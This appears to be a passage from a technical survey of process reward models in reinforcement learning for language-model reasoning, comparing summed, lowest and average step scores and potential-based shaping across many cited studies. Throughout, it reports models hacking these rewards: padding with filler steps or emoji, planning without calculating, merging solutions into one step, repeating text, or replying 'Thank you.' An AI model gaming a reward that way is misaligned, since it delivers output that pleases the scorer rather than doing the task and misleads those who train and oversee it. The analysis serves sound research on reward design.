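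Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, want the charge, because they consider the outcome reward too tolerant of long solutions. They cut each response into segments at points where the model is uncertain about the next token. The potential at each cut is the fraction of short forced completions that give the right answer. The discount for a segment falls in a straight line from 1 towards a floor of 0.9 as the segment gets longer, and each segment receives the advantage

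A_k = R + α × ( γ_k Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k) )

with α = 0.3. If a segment raises the chance of success from 5/8 to 7/8, its shaping term is 0.25 when the segment is very short and 0.16 when it is long enough to reach the floor.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal policy changes, and set out to prove instead that every correct response earns more than every wrong one if α is below 0.5. Their proof counts the outcome reward R once per segment because R appears in every segment's advantage. But this mistakes an advantage for a reward. R is also part of the reward-to-go at every step of an ordinary response, yet the response earns it only once.

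The conclusion holds for their settings even if R counts once. Two responses to the same prompt start from the same potential, so that term cancels. At worst, a wrong response ends with a potential of 1 and a correct one with 0, and the correct one also loses 0.1 at each intermediate cut. The process totals then differ by 1.7 with the eight segments used for their smaller models and by 2.5 with the sixteen used for the larger one. Multiplied by 0.3, these gaps are 0.51 and 0.75, both below 1. Their training has no KL penalty, so the margin condition applies.

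They trained three models and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks against GRPO with outcome rewards only. The table gives averages over the benchmarks.

| Starting model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, SHAPE | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% | 54.7% | 6,111 | 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% | 59.4% | 5,416 | 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 77.5% | 9,650 | 7,404 |

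Responses got shorter as the floor was lowered, as the formula predicts. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the first model used an average of 6,340 tokens with the floor at 0.95, 6,164 at 0.9, 5,720 at 0.8 and 4,580 at 0.7. It is less clear how much of the gain in accuracy comes from the discount, because SHAPE also shifts credit towards the most uncertain tokens within each segment. The ablations do not include a run with the discount fixed at 1, which would have isolated the effect.

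At a floor of 0.7, accuracy collapsed. Ai and colleagues explain that a long segment that raises the chance of success from 7/8 to 1 then receives a negative shaping reward, as it does whenever the floor is below 0.875. This can't be the whole explanation, because they report no collapse at a floor of 0.8, which is also below that threshold. The margin condition doesn't predict the collapse either. With eight segments and a floor of 0.7, α times the largest possible gap is 0.93, so correct responses should still score higher than incorrect ones. However, these sums describe SHAPE only approximately, because it credits each segment with its own shaping reward but not with later ones, which the reward-to-go would include.

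Another of their explanations conflicts with the formula. On hard problems, the GRPO-trained model often ran to the length limit, apparently stuck in loops, while the SHAPE-trained model rarely did. They attribute this difference to the length penalty, which they say ends hopeless attempts early. But the penalty is proportional to the potential, so a response with no chance of success receives no penalty for continuing.

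### A terminal potential that is not zero

The other common departure from the proof's conditions is to give the last state a nonzero potential. For text, this leaves an extra score for the complete response after the intermediate potentials cancel, so the process reward becomes a second outcome reward.

Researchers sometimes accept this knowingly. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) uses nonzero terminal potentials to speed up learning, and the rest of its procedure recovers the original optimum.

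Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, present such a score as leaving the optimal policies unchanged. They trained a "thinking reward model" to judge how well organised and economical a solution is, using only pairs of solutions with correct answers. A sigmoid function turns its output into a quality score q between 0 and 1, and the reward for a response is

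R × (1 − α + αq)

with α = 0.2. Wrong responses get nothing, and correct ones get between 0.8 and 1 depending on their quality. The invariance theorem in the paper states that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as R alone.

The new reward can change which policies are optimal. For example, if the short solution A has a quality of 0.9 and the padded solution B has a quality of 0.5, their new rewards are 0.98 and 0.90. A policy that always answers with B is optimal for R but not for the new reward.

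Zhang and colleagues define the potential of a partial response as its quality score if the final answer is correct, and zero otherwise. The shaping rewards then add up to the quality score of the complete response, which is a non-zero terminal potential. They repeat the Bellman argument from 1999, which lowers the action values in each state by the potential of that state. No reward remains after a response ends, so the shift there must be zero, but they do not impose this condition. Imposing it would cancel the quality bonus. Their potential also depends on whether the final answer is correct, which a partial response does not determine, since the same opening can lead to a right or wrong answer.

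A weaker guarantee, sense (c), does hold. Every correct response earns more than 0.8 and every wrong one earns 0, so on any problem with a correct response, every optimal policy for the new reward is also optimal for R. This suits the design better than preserving the whole set of optimal policies, because the design aims to make the model more likely to produce better-reasoned solutions among the correct ones.

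The gap between R and the new reward is also limited before training reaches the optimum, because a policy's expected reward always lies between 0.8 times its accuracy and its accuracy. Training can raise the expected reward while lowering accuracy, for example by moving the policy from always writing B to writing A 95% of the time and D otherwise. But when the expected reward rises, accuracy can fall by at most a fifth of its starting value.

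In their training runs, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose relative to training on R alone, from 32.5% to 35.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 44.0% to 46.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 20.4% to 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

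## What happens when step scores are added up?

The usual design adds up the step scores, which gives each response the return R + αG. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) expresses the objective for step-level rewards as an expected sum of this kind. With α = 1, the wrong response C has the highest return, as the previous section showed. The last column of the table gives each response's GRPO advantage in a group that contains each response once.

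| Response | Outcome reward R | Process total G | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and short | 1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | −0.60 |
| B, correct and padded | 1 | 5.4 | 6.4 | +0.92 |
| C, wrong and fluent | 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | +1.01 |
| D, empty | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −1.33 |

An update on this group makes C more likely and the short correct solution A less likely.

Using the reward-to-go doesn't single out the mistake in C either. If the mistake is the fourth of the eight steps, its reward-to-go is its own score of 0.3 plus 0.9 for each of the four later steps, or 3.9. If the model had instead finished correctly at that point with one step scoring 0.9, that step would have a reward-to-go of 1.9, so training would favour the mistake.

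### Positive scores favour long responses and negative scores short ones

Adding up positive step scores favours responses with more steps, because each step raises the return even if it contributes nothing to the answer. Negative scores favour responses with fewer steps, since even a step the solution needs lowers the return.

A typical PRM gives scores between 0 and 1, so even a step it rates very poor adds a little to the return. If the language model can always add another step scoring at least 0.1, no response is optimal, because adding a step always gives a higher return. With a length limit, an optimal response exists, but it uses all the available length.

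The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a step reward with the opposite sign, the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. This reward is never positive, because a probability is at most 1. If the scores in the running example are such probabilities, A returns 0.67, B 0.37, D −0.05 and C −1.94, so the short correct solution has the highest return. But on a harder problem whose shortest correct solution takes twelve steps scoring 0.9 each, that solution would return −0.26, and the empty remark D would have the highest return.

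The zero point of the scale matters for the same reason. Subtracting 0.5 from every step score leaves the ranking of steps unchanged, but it lowers the return of an eight-step response by 4 and a two-step response by only 1. In the example, B's return is then 3.4 and C's is 2.6, so the response with the highest return is correct again.

### The experiment by Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues demonstrated the problem in October 2024 by training a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. They trained the PRM on hard labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, using the larger Qwen2-7B-Instruct as the completer.

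These labels help explain why a PRM can score padding highly. A filler step leaves the completer just as able to solve the problem, so it receives the same label as a useful step. If the completer is strong enough, a line that only restates the question can get full credit.

In training, the outcome reward had a weight of 5, the process rewards a weight of 1 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.1. Dividing all three by 5 gives α = 0.2 and β = 0.02 in the notation used so far. At that α, the padded response B would have the highest return of the four (2.08), and C (1.32) would almost match A (1.34).

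The table shows accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, and sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Outcome reward only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Outcome reward plus a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57% | 27.12% |
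| Outcome reward plus process rewards, after one epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |

After one pass through the data, adding process rewards left the model less accurate than it was before training. Gao and colleagues report this early result because performance got much worse in later epochs. The third row is a useful control because its learned score also comes from an imperfect reward model, but each response receives that score only once, and it did no harm.

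Responses grew sharply in length and number of steps during the run with process rewards. The model wrote many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. One response, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, had a return of 146.42. No step can score more than 1 and a correct answer adds 5, so this response must have had more than 140 steps.

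It began with steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), which name the stages of a solution without carrying them out. An emoji (0.20) and the words "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13) came much later. The PRM rated these later steps as probably bad, but their scores were still positive, so each one raised the return.

### Tests with artificial padding

Gao and colleagues also tested the scoring without training a model. They made three padded versions of a correct solution to a word problem about baseball cards. The first added nonsense steps such as "Step done." at the end, the second repeated a step from the middle, and the third repeated the final sentence. Summing the process rewards gave the first two versions much higher returns than the original.

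Two common remedies were tried on the same texts: a length penalty, which subtracts an amount for each step, and length normalisation, which divides every score by the number of steps. Under the length penalty, adding nonsense steps or repeating middle steps still raised the return substantially. Under either remedy, a solution with enough copies of its final sentence scored higher than the original.

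The sign rule explains why a constant penalty per step is hard to set. With a penalty of 0.15, adding the word "ready" would no longer raise the return, but adding the emoji still would. The penalty would have to exceed 0.98 to stop "Understand pattern" from raising the return, and nearly every useful step would then lower the return too. Normalisation fails because repeating a sentence raises the average whenever that sentence scores above the average of the rest.

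### Why did accuracy fall?

Padding alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. A padded solution with a correct answer has a return 5 higher than an equally padded one with a wrong answer, so a model that could add padding freely would maximize its return by padding and still answering correctly. In the running example, a twelve-step version of B would have a return of 11.8 at α = 1, far higher than C's.

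The size of the outcome reward probably explains part of this. Before training, the model answered about 17% of the problems correctly when sampling, so correct answers contributed only about 0.84 to its average return. The reward for a single extra step like "Understand pattern" would offset the loss of all of them. Gao and colleagues measured returns far larger than the outcome reward, but they did not test whether a larger outcome weight would have protected accuracy.

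The KL penalty offered little protection. At the weights used, a step scoring 0.2 still adds more reward than the penalty subtracts, as long as the trained model is less than about seven times as likely to write it as the reference model. Repetitive text can easily meet this condition, because the reference model, like other language models, tends to continue a repetition once it has started.

Rescaling the process rewards by standardising the step scores delayed the drop in accuracy but did not prevent it. Greedy accuracy was 29.66% after two epochs, close to that of the run with only the outcome reward, but had fallen to 12.36% after five.

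Noise in the gradient may also have contributed. If a quarter of the responses are correct, an outcome reward of 5 has a standard deviation of about 2.2 across responses. Suppose the process totals have a standard deviation of 30, which is plausible once some returns exceed 100. The variance from padding is then about 190 times the variance from correctness, so a batch of samples only faintly indicates which responses were right. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation. They compared batch sizes only in runs that used just the outcome reward, where accuracy rose from 29.12% with 1,024 responses per batch to 30.58% with 8,192.

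A length limit can reduce accuracy in two ways. The simpler one is that it cuts off a response before the answer. Gao and colleagues don't report their limit or how many responses reached it, and the response with the return of 146.42 ended without being cut off.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, measured this effect in a newer model on a different task. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools. With process rewards at a constant weight, 44.1% of its attempts hit a limit before finishing, compared with 0.3% with the outcome reward alone, and its average score was 0.334 instead of 0.413. Late in training, the model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often never committed to a result. Their design compares each turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn and does not add up later scores. The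 experiment therefore supports the length-limit explanation but does not test summation.

A length limit also means that useful work takes up space that padding could fill. Suppose a correct solution uses 200 tokens for three steps that score 0.9 each. With the outcome reward of 5, it earns 7.7. Forty five-token padding steps would fill the same 200 tokens and earn 8 if each scored 0.2. The optimal response is then wrong, so better training would not restore accuracy.

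Finally, the model may have written empty steps in place of its calculations. A model of this size usually needs to write out a calculation to get it right, but the step "Plug numbers into formula" scored 0.94 without containing any numbers. This explanation fits the responses that Gao and colleagues show, but they did not test it separately from the others.

### Later training runs

Several later projects reported the same behaviour. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues found in *Stop Summation* (2025) that training on summed process rewards collapsed at step 25, with or without an outcome reward.

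*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes small reasoning models trained with a reward for each sentence that is faithful to a given text. The models learned to write sentences that were correct but added no information, so the training reward includes a penalty for sentences that resemble earlier ones. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early steps that earn partial credit, and it uses a penalty of 0.3 for responses that loop without reaching the exact answer.

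Repetition also appeared outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the model being trained wrote critiques, and the process reward measured how closely they matched human critiques. Late in training, the model repeated the same critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

Such failures can also occur when no scores are added up. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on a single score of 0, 0.5 or 1 that another language model gave to the reasoning in each complete solution. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose to 44.0% over the first 300 training steps. Responses then became much longer, and after step 600 accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward reached its maximum.

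This run did not add up step scores, so the judge itself must have given high scores to long wrong responses. Unlike the main experiment by Gao and colleagues, it also had no separate outcome reward. The result shows that limiting the total reward does not make the reward accurate. It does not weaken the case against summing, because summing adds an incentive for length even when the PRM scores each step reasonably.

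Other results are more favourable to rewards for intermediate work. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one reward function gave a bonus of 3 to any response with at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not the answer was correct. An audit on 1,319 school-level word problems found little sign of simple padding. Responses averaged 6.1 lines. Correct responses had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5) and a larger share of lines with arithmetic. This agrees with the sign rule, because lines after the third earn no extra bonus.

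PRIME, a method that combines step rewards with outcome rewards, is stronger evidence that process rewards don't always ruin training. It updates its reward model throughout training, using only labels for the final answers. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this reduces reward hacking. In a comparison by Cheng and colleagues, a PRIME model averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5% for the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model it was based on.

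*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports successfully training two Qwen2.5-Math models on process rewards alone, with no signs of reward hacking. However, a response's score in those runs was approximately its lowest step score, not the sum of its step scores.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did not use process rewards

The runs with measured collapses used models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on a much larger base model, with 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts.

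DeepSeek gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a small step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, DeepSeek writes that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek still considers PRMs useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but found their benefits in reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation.

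DeepSeek-R1 instead trained R1-Zero, the first version of the model, with fixed rules that check the answer and the format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses became much longer even though no reward depended on the number of steps. Longer responses alone are therefore not a sign of reward hacking. In the runs with process rewards, however, responses grew while accuracy fell.

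R1-Zero's length limit was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Under either limit, a model trained on a summed process reward would have had room for thousands of short filler steps. But DeepSeek does not describe how it combined its step scores and gives no accuracy figures for its attempt to use PRMs, so its experience is weak evidence about summation. The company also cautions that its failure does not mean PRMs cannot produce effective reasoning models.

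## Does scoring a response by its worst step or its average step remove the incentive?

To stop padding from adding to the total, a designer can score a response by its lowest or average step score. Researchers were already using the lowest score to pick the best of several finished solutions when Cheng and colleagues made it a training objective in 2025, in a method called PURE (process supervised reinforcement learning).

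The table applies both rules to the four responses, first alone and then with the outcome reward added at α = 1.

| Response | Lowest score | Average score | Outcome + lowest | Outcome + average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and short | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.8 | 1.85 |
| B, correct and padded | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| C, wrong and fluent | 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.3 | 0.825 |
| D, empty | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

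Without an outcome reward, the empty remark D scores highest whether a response is scored by its worst step or its average step. With an outcome reward, both correct responses score higher than both wrong ones. B still ranks above A, but only because A's second step scores 0.8.

Adding a step cannot raise the lowest score. If the model pads A with four lines that score 0.9 each, its lowest score stays at 0.8, but its average rises from 0.85 to 0.88. Averaging also lets padding offset a mistake. Eight more lines at 0.9 would raise C's average to 0.86, above that of the unpadded A, while its lowest score would stay at 0.3.

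Scoring a response by its worst step has the opposite bias. Each further step can lower the score but never raise it, so without an outcome reward the model does best to stop early.

Both rules can still give different responses different process rewards, so neither preserves the whole set of optimal policies. But if step scores lie between 0 and 1, the process rewards of any two responses differ by at most 1 under either rule. The margin condition therefore holds for any α below 1, however long the responses are. For summed scores and solutions of up to 50 steps, the limit was 0.02. The distortion under a KL penalty is also smaller. At α = β = 0.1, using the lowest score multiplies the odds of B over A by 1.1, while using the sum multiplies them by 40.

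### How PURE turns the lowest score into step rewards

Standard training code expects a reward for each step and adds them up. PURE leaves that code alone and reweights the scores beforehand:

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

The weights sum to 1, and the lowest score gets the largest weight. As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score, so the sum of the reweighted scores approaches that score. As T grows, the weights become equal and the sum approaches the average.

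Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1, which gives A 0.83, B 0.90, C 0.31 and D 0.95. Padding is still slightly rewarded at this temperature, since four extra lines at 0.9 would raise A's total to 0.86. In a comparison on one model, average accuracy was 45.6% at a temperature of 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1.

In the limit, every step up to and including the worst one has the lowest score as its reward-to-go, and every later step has zero. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a wrong solution from training, with three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. Their PRM gave negative scores to the incorrect steps. When the scores are summed, the planning steps have rewards-to-go of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six calculation steps have negative ones. Training on this example would therefore encourage planning and discourage calculating. With the reweighted scores, all nine steps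 have negative rewards-to-go, and the first incorrect step has the lowest.

The negative scores matter more than this example suggests. The reward-to-go leaves out earlier rewards, but in PURE a new step changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Suppose the model has written A's two steps and adds a third, final one. In the limit, a sound step scoring 0.9 gets a reward-to-go of zero, because the worst step came earlier. A mistake scoring 0.3 becomes the new worst step and gets 0.3, so training would favour the mistake. At T = 0.1 the sound step gets 0.19 and the mistake gets 0.30, so the mistake is still favoured.

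If the mistake scores −0.5 instead, its reward-to-go is −0.5 and the order is right. A PRM whose scores never fall below zero lacks this protection. With such a PRM, a designer could give every step the same credit, based on the lowest score in the whole response.

### The training runs

Cheng and colleagues trained three base models on about 8,000 of the harder problems in MATH, using a PRM they had trained on the human labels in PRM800K. They compared outcome rewards alone, PURE's process rewards alone, and a mixture. In the mixture, every problem had process rewards but only about 800 had an outcome reward. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

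| Base model | Untrained | Outcome only | Process only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Summation did much worse. The summed runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 their average accuracy was about 30%, well below that of the untrained model. PURE matched the accuracy of outcome rewards on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, with about 30% of the training steps.

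These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show what happened later in training. With process rewards alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to hack the PRM at about step 270, when the process reward rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run without outcome rewards. Training with the mixture remained stable on this model.

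The mixture's five-point lead over outcome rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less reliable than it looks, because almost all of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The mixture scored 82.5% there, and outcome rewards scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, their averages are 46.0% and 45.3%. The gains on the other two models are smaller but less concentrated in a single benchmark.

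### Three ways the models hacked the reward

In the first hack, models planned without solving the problem. One model, asked to evaluate a trigonometric sum, wrote seven steps with headings such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value" but never calculated anything. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to summing the step scores, which magnifies any difference between the scores of planning and calculation steps.

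The second was to write the whole solution as one step. PURE's code starts a new step at each blank line, and the model learned to leave out blank lines. In Cheng and colleagues' example, a single step contains an entire geometry solution that ends in the wrong answer, √545 instead of 30.

Cheng and colleagues trace this hack to their early choice of baseline, which subtracted the other responses' average reward per step from every step. Suppose that average is 0.2 and two responses each have reweighted scores totalling 0.8. The first step then has an advantage of 0.4 in a two-step response and −0.8 in an eight-step one. This baseline changes what the model learns because the number of subtractions depends on how many steps the model writes. Their replacement subtracts the same amount from each token's reward-to-go, however many steps there are.

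In the third hack, the model replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. This is response D from the running example, and runs without outcome rewards usually ended with it. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM processes text from left to right, so a harmless line gets a high score even when no solution follows. They consider the hack inevitable with such PRMs unless training includes some outcome rewards.

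### How much protection do a few outcome rewards give?

Pan and colleagues write that PURE "solves" the problem of good steps compensating for bad ones. That fairly describes the formula, but an independent rerun shows that it does not make training stable by itself. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used PURE's code to train the same three base models, with three random seeds each and a different PRM trained on the same human labels. Even with outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems, all three models hacked this PRM and ended up giving empty or extremely short replies, which scored about 0.65. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 training steps when it trained on process rewards alone.

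A calculation suggests why the mixture can fail. Nothing in a prompt shows whether the problem carries an outcome reward, so unless the model memorises the problems, a correct answer adds only 0.1 to the reward on average. In the running example, the return is then 1.0 for B, 0.95 for D and 0.9 for A, so a model that had not learned to write B would do best with D, the empty remark. In the rerun, even a model that solved every problem would have needed a reweighted score above 0.55 to beat an empty reply. The rerun did not test other proportions or weights, though the paper suggests they might help.

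The rerun also weakens the claim that left-to-right reading makes empty replies inevitable. The paper's unsupervised PRM also reads left to right, yet the two Qwen2.5-Math models from the previous section trained on it without reward hacking. The third model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to write one correct opening step and stop, which scoring a response by its lowest-scoring step encourages. For example, it would restate an equation, split it into two cases, leave both unsolved and receive a score of 0.99.

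Outcome rewards can also reinforce repetitive responses when the answer checker accepts them. In another run of the mixture, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards. Wrong answers were long and repetitive for some time without doing harm. At step 361, long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted began to appear, and the model collapsed within five updates, at step 365.

Cheng and colleagues tried giving zero outcome reward to the repetitive responses they could detect. This helped little because the model switched to forms of repetition that their detector missed, such as restating a point in near-synonyms. The PRM did not penalize these either, which they attribute to a lack of such text in its training data. Scoring by the worst step doesn't help either, since repeating a true statement many times leaves the lowest score unchanged.

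### Average scores in training

*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compares the two rules on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with all other settings identical. When responses were scored by their average step, the PRM's reward approached 1.0 while accuracy fell to 0.9 percentage points below the untrained model's. When they were scored by their lowest-scoring step, accuracy improved and stayed above the untrained model's. Averaging did far less damage here than summation did in mathematics, as its limited range would suggest.

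Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that rewarding the average step can also lead a model to write more steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a PRM that judges each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards weighted the verdict at 0.6 and the fraction of steps judged correct at 0.4. The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270, with basic additions spread over several lines. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four designs they compared.

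The incentive behind this growth is small. A single bad step lowers the reward by 0.021 in a 19-step solution and by 0.010 in a 39-step one. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify such a difference.

### The model also chooses where each step ends

Every rule so far applies to a response already divided into steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as a function that both cuts a response into segments and scores them, so moving a cut changes the reward even if the words stay the same. In practice, the cuts usually come at markers the language model itself writes. The PRMs described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, produce a score at each blank line or other special marker.

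The model can raise its reward by changing how it formats a response. Adding step breaks gives more scores to sum, whereas scoring by the worst step favors fewer breaks, because every extra score is another chance of a low one. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 5% of sound steps, independently, a correct 20-step solution has a 64% chance of getting at least one such score. If the model merges the same text into two steps and the error rate per step stays the same, the chance is about 10%.

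*Beyond Token Length* (2025) proposes a reward for correct solutions with few steps, counting each paragraph as a step. It proposes this instead of a penalty on tokens because such a penalty can lead a model to drop its reasoning altogether. But a model can lower its paragraph count by deleting blank lines, without shortening its reasoning.

Rahman and colleagues also saw solutions collapse to a single step in another of their designs, which gave each step in a solution of K steps a reward of +1/K or −1/K. They attribute this to dilution, because one correct step earns the full 1 while each of ten earns only 0.1. But ten correct steps still add up to 1, so dilution cannot be the whole cause. The design also subtracts the average reward over all steps in the group from each step's reward, as PURE's early baseline did. If that average is 0.2, a solution with one correct step totals 0.8, while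 a solution with ten correct steps totals −1.

Changing the step marker may not be enough. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that no combination of marker (sentence boundaries, line breaks or explicit step tags) and process reward it tested gave a useful training signal. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of designing a good reward for each step, so the result is not direct evidence about step boundaries.

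In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurements of segment boundaries changing during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed to solve in 64 attempts, and split its responses into segments at the heading marker "###". A judge scored each partial solution from 0 to 1 against a reference solution, and each segment's advantage was the change in that score. Before training, 98.3% of the model's responses contained the marker, usually several times. After training, many contained it once or not at all.

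Xiang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to length clipping, their rule that any response reaching the limit of 16,384 tokens gets a reward of zero. Responses had been growing steadily, then shortened sharply once they began to hit the limit. In a run without clipping, the number of markers continued to vary widely. But that run used a different model, so it does not isolate the effect of clipping. Xiang and colleagues call the interaction an open issue.

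The advantage formula may also have contributed. The first segment has no earlier score to compare with, so its advantage is its own score minus the score of the full response. If a response has no markers, its first segment is the full response, and the advantage is zero regardless of the solution's quality. Once the markers disappear, the process reward therefore gives the model no incentive to produce them again.

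Although the model lost the markers, its accuracy rose during this stage on all four benchmarks, including from 51.5% to 57.5% on the 2026 AIME problems. But step scores showed no clear advantage over a single partial-credit score for the whole response. After a further stage of training on outcome rewards alone, the models that started with step scores averaged 51.3% on the four benchmarks, and those that started with whole-response scores averaged 51.9%.

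## Would a more accurate process reward model be enough?

A more accurate PRM would address only one of the two ways step rewards can go wrong. It would reduce score errors, in which the PRM gives a step the wrong score, but not combination errors, in which the reward formula turns correct scores into a total that favours the wrong response.

### Correct scores, wrong total

Suppose a PRM labels every step of the four responses correctly, giving 1 to a true step and 0 to a false one. The padding in B and the empty remark in D then get only 1s, while C gets seven 1s and one 0. The table gives each response's return, including the outcome reward, at α = 1.

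| Response | Sum of scores | Lowest score | Average score | Scores as a potential, zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and short | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B, correct and padded | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C, wrong and fluent | 7 | 0 | 0.875 | 0 |
| D, empty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Summing the step scores works hardly any better with a perfectly accurate process reward model. C ties with B for first place, and the limit on α rises only from 0.83 to 1. Using the lowest or average step score works here, but only because the outcome reward keeps D from tying with both correct responses.

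Some PRMs treat every step after the first mistake as wrong. If C's mistake is its fourth step, this convention cuts C's process total from 7 to 3. But a model could still write eight true remarks and no answer, for a return of 8, which is higher than B's.

The uninformative sentences that appeared during training in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* were faithful to the source text, so a more accurate checker would have rewarded them too. The remedy, a penalty for repetition, changed what the reward measures. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related pattern in which the reward model rates intermediate conclusions as sound even though they play no part in producing the final answer.

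### Wrong scores, correct optimum

The last column of the table would be the same for any PRM, however bad. Suppose a PRM gets everything backwards, scoring C's mistake 1 and every true step 0. If the designer used these scores as a potential, C would get +1 for making the mistake and −1 for the next step, for a total of zero. If the designer summed them instead, C would tie with A and B.

This protection covers only the optimal policy, so a bad potential can still slow training. It also requires an outcome reward, because the shaping rewards alone add up to zero for every response and so don't favor correct ones. When the PRM is the only reward, its accuracy matters much more.

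### Two PRMs as the only reward

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the AIME 2024 problems, using PRM scores as the only reward. They did not sum the scores, so adding steps did not automatically raise the reward.

One run used a small Skywork PRM that estimates the chance of success after each step, and the reward was its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. The other run used a Qwen PRM that looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest step score. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, but accuracy fell to zero because the model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

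The two runs failed for different reasons. A perfect PRM of the Skywork type would score the last step of a wrong solution zero, so the high scores for wrong answers were errors. The Qwen PRM correctly scored the opening sentence as free of mistakes, and a perfect error detector would have done the same. The Qwen run failed because responses were scored by their worst step without an outcome reward, so the empty remark D scores as well as a full solution. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and do not verify reasoning, which describes the Skywork run better than the Qwen run.

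The role of style in the Skywork run was measured by rewording the trained model's solutions to the AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. If the higher reward came only from better reasoning, rewording should not have affected it. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after the rewording. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%.

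The other 57% may reflect other features that survive rewording, such as a solution's layout, rather than better reasoning, since accuracy barely changed. Tiwari and colleagues give no score for reworded solutions from the untrained model, so some of the drop could come from the rewording itself. That share is probably small, judging by a separate test in which they edited existing solutions and measured the average change in score from the 7-billion-parameter versions of both PRMs.

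| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted into the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |

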